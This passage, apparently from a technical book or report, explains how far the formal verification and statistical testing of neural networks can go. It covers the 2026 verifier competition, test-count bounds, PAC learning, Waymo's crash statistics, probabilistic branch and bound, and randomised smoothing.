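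### What verifiers could do in 2026

The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from one set with tiny networks, but α,β-CROWN still settled 91 percent of the rest. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Task | Weights per network | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
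|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Labelling small photographs (100 labels) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Labelling large photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelling small photographs with a transformer | about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
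| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The first row shows how much the field has advanced since Reluplex. Three tools settled all 186 collision-avoidance problems, and α,β-CROWN often took less than three seconds.

The overall share does not measure how many of the networks in use could be verified, because researchers submitted the problems and the competitors voted on which to include. Some sets leave out easy problems, while others contain only networks small enough for the tools to handle.

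Size alone does not determine difficulty. The network for large photographs has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to bound because they use other non-linear calculations besides ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is doubtful because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, and the designers of this set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could report "proved" every time without being caught.

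Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for small photographs, trained in this way, that labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly. For 66.0 percent of test images, the verifier can also prove that no change of up to 2/255 alters the correct answer. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the images for the first network.

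### The distance to language models

The largest network in the competition has about as many weights as the smallest version of GPT-2, but GPT-2 is a transformer and much harder to verify. Ladner and Althoff wrote in September 2026 that verifiers did not yet scale to the whole model, so they worked on one layer at a time. They proved limits on how far the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret each layer could differ from the original.

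Ladner and Althoff hope to join such proofs together, which would require showing that every possible output of one layer falls within the input range assumed for the next. At the sixth layer, the assumed range was about five times too small. Each calculated output range is an overestimate, and the overestimates grow from layer to layer.

Other researchers have verified something close to GPT-2 by relaxing the problem. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether small changes alter the full model's next token, but relies on an estimated error multiplied by a safety factor.

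At one size of change, the method approved 54 percent of the samples with a factor of 1.5, but some approvals were wrong. With a factor of 2, it approved 40 percent, and tests found no wrong approvals. Choosing a factor because tests found no errors is sensible, but it does not prove that the approvals are correct.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program. It then proves properties of the new mechanism for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The proofs do not apply to the original GPT-2.

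Today's models are far larger. The model in the Feynman experiment has about 1,900 times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2. In October 2026, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still said that exact solvers and bounding methods worked only on small networks, though it predicted that proofs of individual properties would become feasible for models with billions of weights.

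The number of possible prompts is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier may have to try every prompt if it can only run the model and not look inside it. The paper recommends proving properties only for sets of prompts that a compact rule can describe.

It is also unclear what counts as a "small change" to a sentence. For the sentence-classification problems in the competition, researchers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier then checked that a small classifier gave the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any paraphrase outside the box.

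### Proofs about known inputs

One objection to local robustness is that it concerns inputs people already have. A proof about one photograph of a street does not apply to the one the camera takes a second later, which may differ in every pixel by far more than ε. In one set of competition problems, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

One reply is to prove properties of whole regions of inputs, as Katz and colleagues did. Another set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns networks meant to certify that a controller keeps a machine safe, and the property must hold in every state the machine can be in. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. But these networks have at most six inputs, each with a physical meaning, unlike the pixels of a street scene.

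A property can also describe more realistic changes to the input. In one set of 72 problems, a second network slants handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the two networks together. Six tools settled all 72. The proofs cover only the distortions the second network can produce, so their relevance to real handwriting depends on how well that network imitates it.

Researchers have also tried to extend robustness to all inputs at once. No useful classifier can give the same label to every pair of similar inputs, because somewhere between a cat and a dog there must be two almost identical images with different labels. A workable definition has to exempt inputs near the border between labels, for example those that the network classifies with low confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts zonotopes, a type of geometric set that verifiers already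 use for local proofs, to global robustness.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A correct proof about a network can fail to hold for the running program, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which networks commonly use, the numbers that a computer can represent near 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose that one unit adds 100,000,000 to its input and the next subtracts it. For an input of 1, the exact output is 1, but the computer rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000 and outputs 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic could therefore prove that the output is at least 1 whenever the input is at least 1, even though the program breaks this rule.

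Trained networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but somebody could add them deliberately. A verifier can guard against this by widening every range to allow for rounding, which the tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues' result about the order of additions means the allowance must cover every order the hardware might use. A large margin also helps. If the right label leads by at least 0.5 and rounding can change the lead by at most 0.001, the proof still holds.

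Rounding also makes it harder to say what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026 the input has had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases might give different results on other software.

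Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main track, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. Vibecheck, which came second, had no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A competition can expose a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample, so the organisers want every tool to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check.

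## What can be concluded from tests and samples?

Engineers can run a network of any size, even one far too large for a verifier, and count how often it fails. They need people to label the test images, but they don't need a formula for "pedestrian". The failure count can support a probabilistic guarantee, whose strength depends mainly on the number of tests.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after such a record, at a confidence level of 95 percent, set this probability to 0.05:

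(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails on fewer than one trial in a thousand. A system that failed more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. For 99 percent confidence the bound is 4.6/n, which explains the 4,602 demands in Bishop and colleagues' example. At 95 percent confidence, one failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

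The rule assumes that the trials are independent and have the same input distribution as real use, that nobody changes the system during the test, and that somebody notices every failure. Testing under these conditions can be practical for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test bench that ran 320 cases a second on one processor core and checked each answer against an executable specification. At that speed, it takes four hours to run the 4.61 million tests without a failure needed to support a failure rate of one in a million with 99 percent confidence. If a program's only inputs are three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, a 32-core version of the bench could try all 134 million combinations within a day, and the result would be a proof.

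### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter target, whose origin Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. American regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10 million flight hours. If a hundred faults could each cause a crash, each may occur only about once in a billion hours.

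A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the 3/n rule, an engineer would need three times as long without a failure to reach 95 percent confidence. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter case, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. With one copy of the system on test, the average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies, about as many as anybody could usually afford, would reduce it to 114,000 years.

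Faster testing saves time by skipping the idle time between inputs, so it helps only with systems that seldom receive an input. If a system received one input a day and each took a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, which leaves little idle time to skip.

Even with a reliability-growth model, testing can take too long to be practical. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and start again, and a model fitted to the falling failure rates predicts the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the removal of the first fault and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 faults. Because each remaining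 fault is rarer than the last, finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is one failure in about 90 million hours. If all three always failed on the same inputs, the system would fail about once in 280 hours.

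Independently written versions of a program tend to fail together, because people find the same inputs difficult. Suppose each version fails on 10 percent of the hardest tenth of inputs and on no others, so that it fails on 1 percent overall. If failures within that tenth are independent, two versions fail together on one input in a thousand, compared with one in ten thousand if failures were independent across all inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

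That experiment did not settle what happens with much more reliable programs, and Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a 92 percent chance of finding no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate one system failure in about three billion hours, which is 300 times too optimistic. The only safe way to learn how often versions fail together is to measure it, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

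In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but started from an assessor's beliefs. If the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). The assessor would therefore give a program that has run for a year without failing only an even chance of lasting another year. To be 99 percent sure of the fleet's 10 million hours, the assessor would first have to see about a billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the developers' record with similar products, and concluded that it could not make up for the missing hours.

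### The probability that a program is perfect

Since nobody could measure such low rates, the standard for aircraft software prescribed good practice instead. It listed 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 for "hazardous" and 66 for "catastrophic". Regulators associated these classes with failure rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby, who had earlier tried to verify the rules for NASA's backpack, asked why the eight extra objectives for "hazardous" software should make failures a hundred times rarer than for "major" software.

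His answer developed an idea of Littlewood's. Verification is evidence that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. An assessor who is not certain of this can still give it a probability. The probability that the program fails on a randomly chosen demand is then

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero. P(fails | imperfect) is at most 1, so P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect).

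A particular program is either perfect or not, so the probability that it is perfect needs an interpretation. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same task with the same methods, and asking what share would be perfect. In practice, the probability is an assessor's degree of belief.

Claiming that software is perfect suits a requirement about a fleet's whole life, though it may seem extravagant. A fault that occurs once in a billion hours has about a 1 percent chance of occurring in 10 million hours. If an assessor is 99 percent sure that the software is perfect, the probability that it fails is also at most 1 percent, however long the fleet flies.

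Tests can then strengthen the case. Suppose that the assessor is 90 percent sure, after studying the proof, that a program is perfect, and has no idea how often it would fail if it were not. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is at most

(0.1/0.9) × the largest possible value of p(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 0.04/n.

Suppose a program has probability p of failing on each demand, independently of the others, and has handled n demands without failure. If p is high, the program would probably have failed already, and if p is low, it will probably not fail on the next demand. The chance of passing n demands and then failing the next is therefore greatest in between, near p = 1/n. For 10,000 demands, that chance is at most about four in 100,000.

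Rushby's main application is a system with two channels, such as a complex autopilot and a simple monitor that steps in when the aircraft becomes unsafe. If testing shows that the autopilot fails on one demand in 10,000, and the monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two figures gives 10⁻⁸. They can be multiplied because whether the monitor is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, whereas the failure rates of two versions cannot be, because both versions may fail on the same hard demands. Even if an imperfect monitor failed every time the autopilot did, the product would still be an upper bound on the chance that both fail.

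The assessor's doubts about the two channels also have to be independent. If both teams might have misunderstood the same requirement, they are not, so an assessor should reserve some probability for causes that affect both channels. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failures in safety-critical systems, but he leaves them out of the calculation because they would undermine the safety argument for the entire aircraft.

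The weak point is the probability of perfection. Rushby thought an assessor could justify about 10⁻⁴ for the chance that the formal statements are wrong, a similar figure for gaps in the analysis, and 10⁻⁵ for a faulty verifier. He ranked these dangers from personal experience. By the 3/n rule, confirming 10⁻⁴ by counting would take 30,000 comparable verified programs, none of which had ever failed. The formula doesn't help with a pedestrian detector because the detector is known to be imperfect, so P(imperfect) is 1 and the failure rate has to come from testing.

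### Probably approximately correct

Computer science also has a probabilistic guarantee for learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) and which became known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Given enough random examples, a PAC algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a rule with an error rate of at most ε. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" to δ, which allows for an unrepresentative sample. The guarantee must hold for every input distribution, as long as the examples and the later inputs come from the same one. Valiant also required the algorithm to be reasonably fast.

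In the simplest case, the algorithm has a finite list of |H| rules and picks one that fits all n examples. Three steps give the number of examples it needs.

1. A rule with an error rate above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This is the same calculation as in the 3/n rule.
2. The algorithm picks its rule after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every bad rule on the list. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most |H| × e^(−εn).
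3. For this to be at most δ, it is enough that n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If the list has a single rule and δ is 0.05, the formula gives n = 3/ε, which is the 3/n rule again. If each rule instead requires, forbids or ignores each of ten yes-or-no features, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, and 1,400 examples are enough for an error rate of 1 percent.

A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, so the formula requires about 10¹² examples to bound the error rate at 1 percent. With a million examples, the bound is about 11,000, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

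Some language models of this size have been trained on more than 10¹² tokens, but the bound does not apply to them because neighbouring words in a text are not independent examples and no model predicts every next word correctly.

Large networks often do well on new photographs even when the bound is empty. The bound is loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, including ones that training would never reach. But any better bound has to use more than the network's size and its fit to the training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on photographs with random labels. The networks fit the labels almost perfectly but could not predict the random label of a new photograph.

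### Testing on held-out examples

Developers avoid the problem by keeping some examples out of training. Once training is over, the network is a single fixed rule, so the number of rules it was chosen from no longer matters. The number of held-out examples needed is n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), the same formula used in statistical model checking. About 18,500 are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion.

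The examples lose some of this value when developers use them to make choices. If they test 1,000 networks on the same examples and keep the best, the guarantee has to cover all 1,000, which takes about 53,000 examples. If they also redesign the network to fix the errors they see, even 53,000 examples are not enough, because the new network depends on the test set.

The result is also an average over the whole test set. If children appear in 1 percent of the images, a test set of 18,500 contains about 185 images of children, which is only enough to estimate the error rate for children to within ten percentage points. A detector could miss one child in ten and still have an excellent overall score.

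### When the inputs change

All these sampling arguments assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent at night. If 5 percent of the test images are night scenes, the measured miss rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 percent. A taxi company that does half its driving at night will see a rate of 10.5 percent. Adding more test images with the same mix would only make the estimate of 1.95 percent more precise.

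| Argument | What goes wrong after a shift |
|---|---|
| n trials without a failure | p is the failure rate on test inputs and may not be the rate in use |
| PAC learning | ε limits the error rate only for the distribution that supplied the examples |
| Held-out test set | The average over the test examples no longer estimates the average over new inputs |
| Probability of perfection | Nothing, if only the frequencies change; but new conditions may violate an assumption of the proof |

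The last row differs because a proof does not depend on how often each input occurs.

Engineers can allow for a limited shift. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate is at most ten times as high. In the taxi example, night scenes are ten times as common, so the bound is 19.5 percent. But no such factor exists for conditions the test left out, such as snow. The most extreme shift comes from an attacker who sends only inputs that make the system fail.

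### How many miles can show that a car is safe?

Driverless cars are the best-documented modern case. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used the zero-failure formula to calculate that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's true rate were 20 percent better than that of human drivers, the same hundred cars would need about 11 billion miles and 500 years to demonstrate the improvement. The paper concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety through test driving alone before putting them on sale.

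Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Demonstrating the same 20 percent improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's own analysis compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of each city. The crash counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo published.

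| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

This mileage is enough to show that the cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on these streets. The human injury figure is adjusted for the estimated 32 percent of such crashes that people don't report, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The cars had only three serious crashes, but a fleet that averaged more than nine over this distance would very rarely have had so few, and even nine would be 84 percent below the human figure. Some of Waymo's cars were empty, which reduces the number of people who could be hurt, but airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

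An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, they had 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the institute warned that the sample there was small.

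The mileage is too low to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over this distance. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper report from 2026, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit them. The national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With one death, the upper bound is 4.7/n, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. Waymo would need about 435 million miles in total, without a second death, to bring the bound down to that rate. The national rate also includes freeways and country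 roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low.

The injury results do not extend to conditions outside the sample. Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in several cities because of problems around construction sites. Millions of safe miles on city streets could not have shown whether the cars would handle those sites.

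Waymo also combines the miles driven by successive versions of its software, whereas the 3/n rule assumes an unchanging system. Recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown, but a new release could still be worse than the average. Waymo evaluates each release separately before using it on the road. It does not divide the crash record by release, because each release has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison.

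## How can the probability that a neural network fails be bounded?

Developers have the network's weights, but a failure count does not use them. Calculations with the weights can rule out failures in whole regions of inputs, including inputs nobody has tested. A theorem about how people use the network can do the same, even if nobody understands the weights. These methods can therefore achieve more than a test count, but each needs an assumption about what is random.

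### Adding up safe regions

The two-unit network outputs y, the distance between its inputs x₁ and x₂. The claim that y is at most 0.9 does not hold for every input, because (1, 0) gives y = 1. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform, meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The inputs that break the claim then form two triangles in opposite corners of the square of possible inputs. Each triangle has an area of 0.1²/2 = 0.005, so the claim holds with probability 1 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.99.

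Nobody can draw these triangles for a large network, but a program can bound their total probability with a version of branch and bound:

1. Cut the input space into boxes.
2. Use a verifier's bounds to find boxes where the property always holds ("safe") and boxes where it always fails ("unsafe"). The rest are undecided.
3. Add up the probabilities of the safe boxes. The property holds with at least this probability, and with at most 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes.
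4. Cut the most probable undecided boxes into smaller ones and repeat.

For the two-unit network, cutting every undecided square into four gives these totals.

| Side of the newest squares | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1/8 | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 1/16 | 0.977 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 1/32 | 0.980 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

After five rounds, the probability that y is at most 0.9 must lie between 0.980 and 0.994. Only the input is random. The user has to assume its distribution, and the range is certain if that assumption is correct.

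Boetius, Leue and Sutter applied this method to the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). They took one of Katz and colleagues' requirements and asked how often a network breaks it if all inputs are equally likely. The table compares their results for one network with those of two other tools.

| Method | Time | Failure probability |
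|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 10 seconds | 0.17% to 2.92% |
| Boxes | 1 minute | 0.61% to 2.26% |
| Boxes | 1 hour | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| Exact calculation, on a more powerful computer | 8 hours 46 minutes | 1.43% |
| Statistical upper bound | 65 seconds | at most 3.61%, with 99.9% confidence |

Plain testing on random inputs gives a range about as narrow as the one-hour bounds, and a million runs of such a small network take only seconds. By the formula for held-out examples, that many inputs are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 0.33 percentage points, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a larger error. The proof, however, cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample, and it also produces a list of boxes in which the network is safe.

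The number of inputs limits the method more than the number of units. Boetius and colleagues also checked networks that predict from American census data whether somebody earns more than $50,000, using a fairness requirement that compares how often the network predicts this for women and for men. With seven facts about each person, the program finished within half an hour. With eight facts, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, it took more than an hour, although the network had only ten units. Difficulty is expected in theory, because calculating a probability is like counting all the inputs that break the property, which is generally harder than finding out whether any input does, as ordinary verification must.

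### Choosing better cuts

Cutting every box in half wastes effort on entirely safe regions. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) first run the network on random inputs to estimate where outputs change from safe to unsafe, then cut there. They call the resulting boxes "probabilistic hulls". The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the boxes line up with it so that their probabilities are easy to calculate.

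The random inputs only determine where to cut. A verifier then checks every box, so an unlucky sample makes the program slower but cannot make its bounds wrong. On nine of the collision-avoidance networks, the program took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. The ranges it found for the probability of safety were 0.015 to 0.076 wide. Simple halving did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks.

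The method did less well on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. The ranges for four problems were 0.08 to 0.65 wide, and a range as wide as 0.65 is nearly useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

A photograph has thousands of inputs, so *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's units instead of its inputs, as the leading ordinary verifiers do. In the two-unit network, one split is enough. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂, which exceeds 0.9 in one triangle, and if x₁ < x₂, y exceeds 0.9 in the other. The two areas add up to exactly 0.01, whereas splitting the inputs into squares still left a range after five rounds.

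The drawback is that the regions are no longer boxes. Calculating the probability of a many-sided region in 3,072 dimensions is slow, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. They proved that their method is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact probabilities. The published runs therefore give statistical guarantees, nearly all with a stated confidence above 99.99 percent. The true confidence may be somewhat lower, because the program checks its estimates after every split and stops once they are good enough.

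One experiment tested whether, after very faint Gaussian noise was added to small colour photographs, the right label would outscore one randomly chosen rival with probability at least 0.95. For a network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 12.6 million weights, BaB-prob settled all 30 problems in an average of seven seconds. The box method of Boetius and colleagues settled 43 percent within two minutes. For the hardest image network, the better version of BaB-prob settled only a third. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, the box method settled 92 percent of the problems and BaB-prob settled 48 percent.

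These runs do not show an advantage over plain testing. If a network correctly labels 180 out of 180 noisy copies of a photograph, that already supports, with 99.99 percent confidence, a probability of at least 0.95 that it labels such a copy correctly. Splitting would add more if a program could calculate the probabilities exactly.

Marzari and colleagues use sampling at an earlier stage, to estimate the range of each unit from random inputs. They then put those ranges into the straight-line bounds of an ordinary verifier. By the 3/n rule, the largest of 3,000 sampled values exceeds all but 0.1 percent of possible values, with 95 percent confidence. With at least 99 percent confidence, they certified changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could.

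The remaining 0.1 percent can contain the dangerous cases. In the earlier example of a score that adds up 3,072 numbers, even the largest of several thousand random changes would move the score by less than 1, while an attacker could move it by 12. Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how far the true extreme lies beyond the sample, but here they would have to extrapolate a long way, from less than 1 to 12.

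### Randomised smoothing

A network that withstands random noise may still fail against an attacker. Randomised smoothing converts a classifier that is robust to random noise into a new one that is provably robust to attack. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and a second group strengthened their guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the first tight guarantee, meaning one that nobody can improve without knowing more about the classifier.

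Start with any classifier f. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds random noise to x and returns the label that f is most likely to give the result. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each number in the image. If f gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g gives the same label to every image less than a distance R from x, where

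R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, because a Gaussian quantity has a 99 percent chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its average. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

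The proof uses the worst classifier that fits these probabilities, which divides the images with a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from x. An attacker who moves the image straight towards this boundary lowers the probability of the top label as follows.

| Distance moved | Probability of the top label, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |

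g's answer cannot change until the probability falls to one half. Any other classifier with the same probabilities at x does at least as well.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the network can be any size. The only randomness is in the noise that the program adds, and the result covers every change to the input within the radius. It is a true-or-false claim about g and doesn't apply to f, which an attacker may still fool with a tiny change.

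Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Because this is an estimate, each certificate has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the data only support p_A ≥ 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ = 0.5.

The test used a 50-layer network and 500 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. An image counts as certified only if the predicted label is also correct.

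| Radius | Certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. In ordinary use, the program can label an image from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds, but it then gives no answer for 12 percent of images because the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could make this happen much more often.

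A radius of 1 covers changing one number from black to white, or changing 1,000 numbers by eight brightness steps each. It does not cover changing all 150,528 numbers in an image of this size by one step each, because that change has a length of about 1.5. Smoothing is therefore weaker than it may seem against faint changes spread over a whole image, which are the kind ordinary verifiers usually consider.

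Later work has improved the results. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes training the base classifier on attacked images, choosing the amount of noise to maximise the radius, and using uneven noise to certify regions that are not round. It also reports negative results about the method's limits. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put an image denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and certified 71 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

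### Heuristic arguments

Smoothing deals with small changes to a given image. It does not help with an output that occurs once in a billion varied prompts, which a test of a million prompts would almost certainly miss. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to estimate the probability of such rare outputs by reasoning from the network's weights, without a full proof.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose a default for this kind of reasoning. They suggest estimating P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) when P(A) and P(B) are known but nothing is known about how A and B are related, and revising the estimate if a connection is noticed later. Their main example is prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.168. The default estimate for the number of pairs x and x + 2 that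 are both prime is 1,000 × 0.168² ≈ 28. The true number is 35. Much of the difference arises because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. With all the known corrections, the estimate is about 37.

The same default gives an estimate of 28 for pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one number in each pair is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that the default would assign probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many of these pairs. The estimate's probabilities do not include the chance that somebody will notice a new connection.

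The two-unit network has a connection of this kind, because one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁. Each unit outputs more than 0.5 with probability 0.125, so the default estimate of the probability that both do is 0.125² ≈ 0.016. Taking the connection into account lowers the estimate to zero, since the two differences can't both be positive.

This is default reasoning, as in the Tweety example, but with numbers. Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties the program should have, such as not changing its answer in response to irrelevant arguments, but they know of no program that has all six. They also do not expect every valid argument to improve the estimate. A heuristic estimate can therefore be useful, but it does not give a bound on a probability, not even one that holds only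 at a given confidence level.

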